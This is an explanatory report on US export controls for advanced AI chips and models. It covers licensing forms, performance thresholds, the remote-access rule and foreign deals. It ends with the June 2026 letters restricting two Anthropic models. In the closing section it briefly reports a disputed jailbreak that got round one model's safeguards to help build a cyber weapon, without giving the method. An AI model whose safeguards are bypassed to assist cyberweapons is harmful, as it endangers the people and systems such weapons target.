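# Export licenses for advanced AI chips and models: forms, charges and legal classification

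## What is an export license, and who can require one?

An export license is a government's permission for a particular export that would otherwise be unlawful. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues these licenses for goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Since October 2022 it has required them for the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) chips sold to China, and in June 2026 the government briefly applied the same kind of control to two AI models.

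An ordinary export license is free. But in August 2025, the American chip designers Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15 percent of their China revenue from certain chips in return for licenses. In January 2026, the government imposed a 25 percent duty, which it collects as an import tariff. Lawyers disagree about how to classify such payments, and four terms recur in the dispute. A tariff is a duty that a government charges on goods crossing its border, usually imports. A tax is a compulsory payment that raises revenue for the government. A fee is a payment for a particular service or benefit that the government gives the payer. A sanction is a restriction on dealings with a named country, company or person, meant to punish or to force a change of conduct.

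The Bureau of Industry and Security gave its reasons for controlling the chips in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). China was spending heavily on modernizing its armed forces, partly through "military-civil fusion", a strategy of putting civilian technology to military use. That modernization draws on data processing, analysis and AI work, which advanced chips and supercomputers speed up.

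### The statute, the agency and the list

BIS gets its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which Congress passed as part of that year's defense authorization act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026), ECRA directs the President to control exports of "dual-use" items by both American and foreign persons, and BIS administers the act on the President's behalf. Dual-use items are those with civilian as well as military, terrorism, weapons or law-enforcement applications.

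The two main sections of ECRA are 1753, which authorizes the regulation of exports, and 1754, which sets out BIS's powers. BIS may keep a list of controlled items, prohibit unauthorized exports, require licenses, and take any other action necessary to carry out the act, so long as no other law prohibits it. It can put new rules into force immediately, without publishing a draft for comment. ECRA also bans fees on license applications and excludes much of the usual court review. Both provisions are directly relevant to the payments of 2025 and 2026.

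BIS issues the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under ECRA. Their core is the Commerce Control List, in which every entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). ECCN 3A090 covers advanced AI chips, with the "3" standing for electronics and the "A" for physical goods. Entry 4A090 covers computers that contain such chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) simplified 3A090 and added ".z" paragraphs to nine other entries, so that products containing a controlled chip would be covered even if they belonged to a different category. Goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labeled EAR99, and most of them can be exported to most places without a license.

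Other agencies can require export licenses too. The State Department controls weapons exports, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers embargoes, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Energy Department control exports of nuclear equipment and know-how. BIS controls AI chip exports and can require a license through a published rule or a notice to a single company.

### Export, reexport, transfer and deemed export

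"Export" has a wider meaning in the EAR than in ordinary speech. The definitions are in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the regulations.

- An **export** is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. If the goods only pass through another country on the way, the law treats them as exported to their final destination.
- A **reexport** is a shipment of an item under the EAR from one foreign country to another.
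- An **in-country transfer** is a change of end user or end use inside a single foreign country. The chip need not move at all.
- A **deemed export** is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. The law treats it as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

Deemed exports concern knowledge rather than hardware. Letting a Chinese engineer in California read the controlled design files for a chip may be a deemed export, since visual inspection and conversation both count as release. The definition excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

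### Why American rules reach a chip made in Taiwan

Nvidia's H200, the chip at the center of the 2026 arrangement, is an American design that TSMC fabricates in Taiwan, so a direct shipment from there to Shanghai would never enter the United States. BIS has authority over the chip only if it is "subject to the EAR". Under Part 734, that includes everything located in the United States, even goods in transit, and everything of US origin wherever it is. It also includes foreign goods if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of their value, or more than 10 percent for a few destinations such as Iran and North Korea.

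A chip fabricated abroad may contain little American content by value, so a content test could miss it. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by looking at how the chip came to be made. Under the version for advanced computing, a foreign-made chip is subject to the EAR if it meets either of two conditions:

1. It is the direct product of specified technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, such as controlled American design software.
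2. It comes from a plant that is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or a "major component" of the plant is.

A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing machines. American export rules can therefore cover a production line's whole output if even one essential machine was made with listed American technology and the output also fits 3A090, 4A090 or one of the related .z entries.

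The rule applies to chips bound for anywhere in the world. BIS withdrew much of its earlier worldwide licensing scheme in November 2026 but kept this reach. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, treats the reach as a major development in its own right.

Whether a shipment subject to the EAR needs a license depends on what the chip is, where it is going, who will have it and what they will do with it. For example, an H200 shipped from Taiwan to a German company's data center in Germany is subject to the EAR, but its destination does not trigger a license requirement.

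### Total processing performance

What the chip is comes down mainly to one number. BIS measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP), and the full definition stands in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations (D = A × B + C), in trillions per second. These computations are the basic step of the matrix arithmetic in AI models. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each one as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. Manufacturers' datasheets normally include this doubling, so TPP is usually the datasheet figure times the bit length. The bit length is the number of bits in the largest input to the multiplication. Including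 it makes TPP comparable across number formats, since many chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. In BIS's example, a chip can reach a TPP of 4,800 with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

If the formats give different results, the highest one counts. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together. The calculation uses the speed for "dense" matrices, without the gain some chips get from skipping zeros.

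That last point changes the answer for the H200. Nvidia's published specifications list 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second with zero-skipping, which is equivalent to 1,979 trillion without it. Multiplying 1,979 by 8 gives a TPP of 15,832. The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia made for the Chinese market and the main subject of the 15 percent arrangement. It performs 296 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368.

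BIS uses a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimeters. This lets BIS control small chips that a buyer could combine into a powerful system. Both Nvidia products use a die of about 814 square millimeters.

| | Dense 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Performance density | Classification by performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
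| H20 | 296 trillion | 2,368 | 2.9 | Below 3A090.a and 3A090.b |
| H200 | 1,979 trillion | 15,832 | 19.4 | 3A090.a |

Paragraph 3A090.a covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The H200's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold. Paragraph 3A090.b covers a middle band of chips, those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. The H20 falls just outside this band because its TPP is 32 points below 2,400 and its density is slightly below 3.2. It became subject to a license requirement only in April 2025, when the government wrote to Nvidia directly.

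A later threshold, 21,000, comes from the January 2026 rule that eased the review of some sales to China. The H200 falls well below it. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that BIS gives as an example, falls just below it, at roughly 20,900 on AMD's published figures. If BIS had counted zero-skipping, the H200 would have scored 31,664 and exceeded the threshold.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, estimate that the policy change could shrink the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. The first gap is about 6.7 times the second, which is also the ratio of the H200's TPP to the H20's. Calling the H200 "uncontrolled" is imprecise, though, because it still needs a license for China. The policy changed how BIS judges the application.

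### From classification to decision

Suppose, then, that Nvidia wants to sell H200s to a company in Shanghai. It has classified the chip as 3A090.a, and the next check is the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and China belongs to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Advanced AI chips need a license for that group and for two others, D:1 and D:4. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that chips sent there would end up elsewhere. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt in those five countries if the seller meets reporting requirements. (The same rule writes "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever earlier ones wrote "AI", following an executive order.)

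A license can be required because of the end user as well as the destination, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the requirement by taking delivery in Germany. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), the requirement applies to any entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. Sellers must also check the Entity List, BIS's register of foreign organizations that face extra restrictions. In September 2025 BIS extended those restrictions to companies owned 50 percent or more by listed organizations, but then suspended the change. The suspension now runs through January 10, 2027, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026).

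The November rule went furthest on the remaining check, end use. A Chinese company can rent computing power over the internet from chips in a friendly country's data center. BIS now requires a license when the seller knows that the data center will provide such customers with a significant amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster give the threshold as 12 million TPP in aggregate, which 758 H200s would exceed. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, are exempt. The requirement also covers a data center that starts serving such customers after it has received its chips, because the definition of an in-country transfer includes a change in end use even when the hardware does not move.

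The Shanghai sale needs a license because of its destination alone, so Nvidia must apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the application to include the total TPP of each item and a purchase order, which may be contingent on approval. If the Bureau grants the license, it generally limits the quantity to what the buyer has ordered.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and the other agencies that review an application start from a published policy, which ranges from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. For the H200, the starting point depends on the route. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule, provides for case-by-case review of applications to export the chip from the United States to a user in China if they meet certain conditions. An application to send the same chip to the same buyer directly from Taiwan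 still faces a presumption of denial. A seller with a Taiwanese supplier therefore has a strong reason to bring the chips to the United States first, and the government collects its 25 percent on that leg of the journey.

The conditions are demanding. Among other things, Nvidia must certify that:

- the sale will not delay orders from customers in the United States or divert foundry capacity from them;
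- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely.

An independent laboratory in the United States must confirm the chips' specifications before each shipment leaves, and it may test a sample to do so. BIS may still refuse a license even if these requirements are met.

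A license covers only the transaction that BIS approved. If the Shanghai company later passes the chips to another firm across town, that is an in-country transfer, which needs its own license. BIS reviews the application under a presumption of denial.

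## What forms does permission to export AI chips take?

The Shanghai license covers one sale to one buyer. BIS also gives broader permissions, some of which let a seller ship thousands of chips without submitting an application. It can also impose a license requirement very quickly by sending a letter. These instruments differ mainly in whom they bind and how much BIS decides in private.

### Individual licenses

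BIS issues an individual license to one applicant, for particular items going to particular parties. The license usually lasts four years. BIS shares the decision with the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which have 30 days to make a recommendation under a 1995 executive order. If they disagree, the chair of an interagency committee decides. A department that objects can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to cabinet level and finally to the President. The order allows 90 days to settle a case or send it to the President.

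BIS exercises much of its discretion through the conditions it attaches to a license. It may limit who uses the chips or require security measures at the site or regular reports, and breaking a condition violates the EAR. In November 2025, for instance, Microsoft disclosed that it had obtained licenses to ship Nvidia's GB300 chips to the United Arab Emirates (UAE), with computing power equal to 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100s. The licenses came with updated technology safeguards.

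### Review policies

A review policy sets how officials must judge a license application, but it does not authorize the exporter to ship. Under a presumption of denial, the agencies refuse unless the applicant persuades them otherwise. Under case-by-case review, they start with no presumption either way but can still refuse. BIS can change the policy by publishing a rule, without changing the list of controlled chips.

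The policy for the H200 now depends on where a Chinese company wants to use the chips and whether it buys or rents them. The January 2026 rule eased the policy only for users in China and Macau. The Federal Register text keeps the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' sites elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security chose case-by-case review for rented computing power in November.

| How a Chinese company gets access to H200s | Starting point for the application |
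|---|---|
| Buys them for a site in China, with shipment from the United States | Case-by-case, if the January conditions are met |
| Buys them for its own site in a country such as Singapore | Presumption of denial |
| Rents a large number of them in another company's data center abroad | Case-by-case |

A Chinese company is therefore in a better initial position to get H200s approved for Shanghai than for its own data center in Singapore.

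### License exceptions

A license exception is a standing permission in the published regulations. Any exporter who meets its terms may ship without applying for a license, so BIS exercises most of its discretion when it writes the terms.

Some exceptions let BIS veto their use. In October 2023, BIS created one called Notified Advanced Computing for less sensitive chips going to China. The seller notified BIS at least 25 days before shipping, and BIS could clear the shipment or require a license. BIS had in mind products like Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers. Its TPP of about 5,285 exceeds the 4,800 threshold, but Nvidia did not design or market it for data centers.

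Another exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, lets companies send controlled chips abroad for development, production or storage, though not to arms-embargoed countries. BIS introduced it in January 2025 as part of a much larger rule. BIS has since repealed most of that rule, but according to Morrison Foerster, this exception survived. It matters for Malaysia, a center of chip packaging and testing, because most shipments of advanced chips there now need a license.

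### Validated end-user status

Validated end-user status belongs to the buyer. BIS examines a foreign company once and, if it approves, American exporters can send that company specified items under a general authorization. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that BIS extended this program to data centers in October 2024. The host country's government also had to assure the United States that the technology would be safe and secure. An approved operator could receive 50 shipments of H200s without a separate license for each. BIS said it aimed to build "trusted ecosystems" for the responsible use of advanced chips.

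BIS can also withdraw the status. In August 2025, it announced that Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip plants in China would lose theirs at the end of the year. The status had let the plants receive American chipmaking equipment without individual licenses. Reuters later reported that the government had approved shipments for 2026 under a system of annual approvals.

### Is-informed letters

Unlike an exception, an is-informed letter adds a license requirement. BIS tells a company that it now needs a license for a named item because of an unacceptable risk that someone will divert the item or use it for a prohibited purpose. The letter binds only the company that receives it. BIS does not have to publish it, define a technical threshold or invite comments. The EAR's procedural limits are light. A designated senior official must give or direct the notice, and written notice must follow an oral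 one within two working days.

The H20 is the leading example. Nvidia had designed the chip to stay below the thresholds in 3A090, so it could sell the H20 to China without a license. On April 9, 2025, the government informed Nvidia that it would need a license, and on April 14 it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The public learned of this from Nvidia's securities filing the next day.

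According to the filing, the requirement covered the H20 and any other Nvidia chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip moves data to and from its memory, and interconnect bandwidth is how fast it exchanges data with other chips. TPP doesn't measure either of these. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer, where fast connections between chips matter as much as the speed of each chip.

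Nvidia warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for inventory and purchase commitments, and later recorded $4.5 billion. AMD disclosed a similar license requirement for its MI308 and possible charges of about $800 million.

BIS had used the same kind of letter in August 2022 to stop sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China, six weeks before it published its first general rule on AI chips. A letter can thus impose controls until a rule is ready. When no rule follows, the recipient negotiates with the government over terms that no competitor or court has seen. The government used letters again in June 2026, for access to two AI models.

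### End-use controls

An end-use control depends on what someone will do with an item. BIS issues these controls as general rules, and they bind anyone who has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that the use will occur, and BIS can infer knowledge if a seller deliberately avoids finding out. A seller who ignores obvious warning signs is at risk even if the chip and its destination would otherwise raise no issue.

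BIS has combined this approach with tests based on ownership. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) issued guidance reminding exporters that the license requirement for companies with a Chinese parent still applied worldwide. The requirement did not stop those companies from renting the same chips from a foreign data center, and BIS had long treated such rentals as outside its authority.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, covers the history of that position. In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed this view in 2014. The customer sends in data and gets results back, while the chip stays where it is. Before November 2026, a data center could therefore rent computing capacity to customers in countries it could not have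 shipped the chips to.

### The rule of November 19, 2026

The new rule regulates rental but does not classify it as an export. Section 744.24 of the EAR requires a license to move chips to the data center or to change their use there. The requirement applies when a customer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in any D:5 country or Macau gets a significant amount of computing power. The law firm concludes that the rule narrows the 2009 position without entirely reversing it.

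The data center can be in any foreign country, and indirect access counts too. An American cloud company's site in Ireland faces the same test as a Malaysian company's site in Johor. A sale to a data center in Virginia appears to fall outside the new section, because the chips do not leave the United States and an in-country transfer takes place only within a foreign country.

The section covers chips in 3A090 (except the high-bandwidth memory in 3A090.c), computers in 4A090, the related .z items, and associated software and technology. Morrison Foerster points out that reexporters and foreign transferors cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign goods with a small share of American content. Controlled American items remain subject to the rule even as part of a foreign-made system.

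#### How many chips the threshold allows

A "significant" amount means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which takes 758 H200s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96). That many chips would fill about 95 standard eight-chip servers, while leading developers train their models on clusters of 100,000 chips or more. It takes 572 of the most powerful chips that can qualify under the January rule, which have a TPP just under 21,000, to exceed the threshold. It takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 according to the company's published figures.

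An operator that splits its chips between buildings may still reach the threshold, because BIS adds together "linked data centers", which share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single whole. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to assess whether BIS would treat the sites as linked, and to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

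If a data center operator in Japan buys 2,000 H200s for Japanese customers and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese AI developer, the operator needs a license for the change of use, even if it had no part in the original export.

#### Services that had already begun

Data centers that were already providing computing power above the threshold face a separate deadline. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, they must obtain a license within 90 days of the effective date if they want to continue, or "face future export restrictions". The 90 days end on February 17, 2027, and an operator whose application is still pending then will have missed the deadline.

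This provision has a less clear legal basis than the rest of the section. If the chips arrived years ago and the customers have not changed, it is hard to identify a new export, reexport or transfer that needs a license. The threat of future restrictions still gives BIS leverage, because most operators will want more American chips. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's assertions about the status of earlier deployments "contestable". Operators can point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, which they could reasonably have relied on.

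Shipments already on their way when the rule took effect have a different grace period. If they meet certain conditions, the exporter has 30 days to complete them under the old rules.

#### Five countries and a wider power

The rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the licensed destinations, and the Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor. The Bureau threatens countries that tolerate evasion with restrictions on their exports to the United States, new license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. It can also put the companies involved on the Entity List.

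According to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), the exemption for American companies in these countries depends on monthly reports. Under the exemption, an American cloud provider can receive H200s in Johor without the license that a Malaysian competitor in the same industrial park would need. The exemption does not extend to section 744.24, so the American provider also needs a license if it serves Chinese companies above the threshold.

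#### Chips that BIS presumes to be controlled

The rule also covers companies that make and package chips for others. Under an earlier rule, from January 2025, BIS presumes that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are for data centers unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. The presumption addresses the risk that a customer will misdescribe an AI chip to get a foundry to make it.

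One way to overcome the presumption is to show that a chip is too small to be a leading AI processor. The law firm ArentFox Schiff, for example, describes a test under which a packaged chip without high-bandwidth memory must have fewer than 35 billion transistors if exported in 2027, and fewer than 40 billion if exported from 2029. The November rule gives designers in countries that face a license requirement for AI chips fewer ways to overcome the presumption. A foundry may now have to apply for a license even if it believes a designer's chip is harmless.

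#### Who wrote the rule

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. BIS normally drafts its own regulations, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that they had never seen another BIS rule with outside authors. BIS still issued the rule under its own authority, and its officials will decide on applications.

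The Commerce Department relied on ECRA to issue the rule without taking public comments first, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, and can revise the rule afterwards, but the rule binds exporters in the meantime.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and its three tiers

The November rule also repealed most of a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had published in its last week. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to export advanced chips to almost every country, but eased the requirement for destinations the United States trusted more. Observers described the system as having three tiers, though BIS did not use that term. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI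 Diffusion Rule.

| Tier | Countries | Treatment of advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and close allies, including Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Broad license exception, with certifications |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Singapore | Licenses within a national quota, plus exceptions for small orders and approved companies |
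| 3 | Arms-embargoed countries and Macau, including China | Presumption of denial |

Even companies in the top tier faced some limits. According to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra, the recipient had to certify that it would not transfer the chips outside the favored countries, including by renting out access to them. If shipments totaled more than 253,000,000 TPP, or about 16,000 H200s, BIS had to receive the certification before the first export. The Biden administration had therefore already tried to limit remote access through promises from buyers.

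Each country in the middle tier had a basic quota of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 49,900 H200s. An exception for small orders let a company receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year without using the quota. That equals about 1,700 H200s, more than twice the number that now triggers a license requirement for remote access by Chinese companies.

Larger buyers could seek validated end-user status. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule divided this status into two kinds. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries could obtain a universal authorization to build data centers in most of the world. Companies from other countries, except those under arms embargoes, could obtain a national authorization for specified locations. BIS gave the example of a company that first imports chips under licenses, with those imports counting against the host country's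 quota. Once the company has national status, it gets its own allocation and no longer draws on the country's quota.

Under the tiers, each country would have known in advance roughly how many chips it could expect. The tiers also angered governments in the middle group, and chip companies objected to losing sales. The November rule sets no national quotas for destinations that still need a license. It also removes 4E091, the classification for the trained parameters of AI models.

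### Approvals negotiated with the UAE and Saudi Arabia

After abandoning the tiers, the Trump administration negotiated with individual governments. The UAE and Saudi Arabia belong to Country Group D:4, so exports of advanced chips to either country had required a license since 2023. A negotiated approval still takes the legal form of a BIS license. The talks shape how many chips BIS allows, who receives them and what the other government offers in return.

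In May 2025, the United States and the UAE announced an AI partnership and a data center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. According to the White House, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance data centers in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. It also promised to align its national security regulations more closely with American ones and to protect American technology from diversion. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement allowed the UAE to import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to the Emirati company G42.

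BIS issued the first licenses months later. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that they came after the UAE presented specific plans for matching investment in the United States, and that they did not cover chips for G42 itself. The timing suggests that investment affected the decision, whether or not the licenses required it.

In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and to Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided it met strict security and reporting requirements. The same week, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that Saudi Arabia would raise its planned investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. That pledge covered far more than AI and is less directly linked to the chip approvals than in the Emirati case.

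Of the published commitments, the security requirements are ordinary license conditions, which BIS can enforce by penalizing a violation or refusing further exports. The investment promises belong to political agreements between governments. ECRA keeps license files confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether BIS also wrote any of the investment terms into the licenses. Unlike the payments that the government later sought on sales to China, the investments go into American projects rather than to the Treasury, and the investor owns something in return.

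### How the European Union grants permission

The European Union's dual-use regulation of 2021 sorts authorizations mainly by breadth. An individual authorization lets one exporter supply one end user or consignee. A global authorization also belongs to one exporter, but it can cover a category of items and several end users or countries. National authorities issue both types, normally for up to two years. A general authorization is open to every exporter that meets its published conditions, much like an American license exception. EU001, for example, covers exports of most listed items to partners such as the United States, Japan and Switzerland.

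The American validated end-user program has no close equivalent among these. A global authorization goes to an exporter with reliable internal controls, whereas validated status goes to a buyer and is useful to all of its American suppliers. The EU does have a counterpart to the is-informed letter, since national authorities there can tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs authorization because of its possible military or weapons-related use.

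A European exporter may have to comply with both European and American export controls. If a German company resells an H200 to a buyer in Singapore, a German authorization does not replace the American license for the reexport.

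## Can access to an AI model be licensed as an export?

A license requirement applies to a chip only when it is shipped abroad or when its user or use changes there. But a developer can let foreign customers use an AI model without sending the model abroad. A customer in Toronto, for example, can send questions to a model on a server in Virginia and read the answers. In January 2025 BIS wrote a license requirement for sending models abroad, and for 18 days in June 2026 the Commerce Department required a license for foreigners to use two models. Whether the department had the power to require a license for use also matters for license charges, because the government can ask for something in return for a permission only if it may lawfully withhold that permission.

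### ECCN 4E091 and the control on weights

The AI Diffusion Rule added ECCN 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, where "E" stands for technology. The entry covered a model's parameters, which BIS defined as any value learned during training. Most of these are weights, the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Training a leading model takes thousands of advanced chips and several months, but its weights can be copied onto ordinary storage. Someone who obtains them can run the model independently and more easily remove the developer's safeguards.

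BIS set the threshold at 10²⁶ training operations, or 100 trillion trillion, because the amount of computing used in training is a rough proxy for a model's abilities. One H200 running constantly at its peak 8-bit speed would need about 1,600 years to reach that total. A cluster of 100,000 would need about six days at peak speed, and longer in practice because chips run below their peak during training. BIS did not control models below the threshold because copies of their weights were already stored around the world.

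The entry also excluded published weights and closed models weaker than the best published one, which nobody would have a reason to steal. For most destinations, BIS would have reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. Companies headquartered in the United States or 18 close partners could have used a license exception if they met security requirements. Their foreign employees could have worked with the weights without a deemed-export license.

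BIS deliberately did not restrict access to the most advanced models, so people abroad could keep using them through applications and application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one program send requests to another. BIS expected this to spread the models' benefits while the weights stayed secure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and never enforced it. According to Morrison Foerster, the formal rescission in November 2026 deleted 4E091 and other provisions. The entry was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, but the Commerce Department relied on other provisions when it acted against Anthropic.

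### The June 2026 letters

The American AI developer Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both are the same underlying model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's alert *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic released Fable to general users with safeguards and Mythos to a more limited group with some safeguards lifted.

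Officials soon learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes two competing accounts of it. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had demonstrated a jailbreak that could help make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found only a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

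At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, the letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to apply for a license before any export, reexport or in-country transfer of either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* lists the covered transactions, which included releasing a model to a foreign person inside the United States, even an Anthropic employee.

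Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski point out in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that companies and public bodies in allied countries had no notice of the shutdown and no claim under their contracts. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter urging Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

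Lutnick partly did so on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his second letter, which let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to the organizations listed in an annex. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organizations and of Anthropic. Fable stayed offline. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day to a short list of government-approved partners.

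On June 30, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He attributed the decision to BIS's evaluation of the diversion risks the models "now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

At both steps, Lutnick removed a license requirement instead of granting a license. His June 26 letter worked much like a license exception, but it covered only one company and a closed list of its customers. Anthropic made a commitment during the negotiations, as the UAE had done over chips, but Anthropic's commitment concerned future releases of its models, and no payment was announced.

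### Did the cited provisions support the letter?

The law firm alert Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two substantive grounds in the June 12 letter:

- **Section 4817(b)(1)** of Title 50 of the US Code, which is part of ECRA, authorizes interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security.
- **Section 744.22(b)** of the EAR lets BIS require a license for an item when there is an unacceptable risk of its use in, or diversion to, military intelligence in certain countries.

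Section 4817 suits an urgent case in that it allows interim controls. Congress's example of such a control, informing a person that an export needs a license, closely describes an is-informed letter. But the power applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include public notice and comment. Four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether his department had complied. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), released by Rep. Liccardo's office, also asked whether unrestricted models had the same capability and what would persuade the department to restore access.

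According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, testified at a House hearing in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that the law did not require one. He said that BIS consults the State, Defense and Energy Departments on license applications but does not necessarily do so on is-informed letters.

That answer is more convincing for section 744.22 than for section 4817. BIS's practice with letters cannot replace an interagency process that Congress wrote into the statute. The government might respond that an interim control would be useless in an emergency if it had to wait for a slow identification process to end. But the statute ties interim controls to technologies already identified, and no one has pointed to a notice that identified these models.

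Section 744.22 avoids the procedural problem but covers only military-intelligence uses and users in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lutnick's requirement applied to every foreign person, regardless of nationality or occupation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* contrasts this breadth with the usual is-informed letter on semiconductors, which requires a license for dealings with specific counterparties.

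The government can defend the worldwide requirement as a guard against diversion. A Chinese agency could open an account through a company in a friendly country, and Anthropic had admitted that it could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis, but it knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds.

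The risk of diversion might justify more checks on users everywhere, but a ban on all unlicensed foreign use needs a stronger argument. BIS could have kept to the regulation by requiring a license only for users in the listed countries and anyone acting on their behalf, and let Anthropic decide how to screen everyone else. Anthropic might still have shut the models down while it built the screening.

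### Is a model "technology"?

Both provisions also depend on how the law classifies an AI model. ECRA defines technology as information "necessary for the development, production or use" of an item, and the EAR uses "required" instead of "necessary". The design files for an H200 easily meet this definition because nobody can make the chip without them. Mayer Brown object that Lutnick never identified the items for which Fable and Mythos were necessary. They add that the Commerce Department had not previously treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology includes the word "models", but the word has been there since at least 1996 and did not refer to AI.

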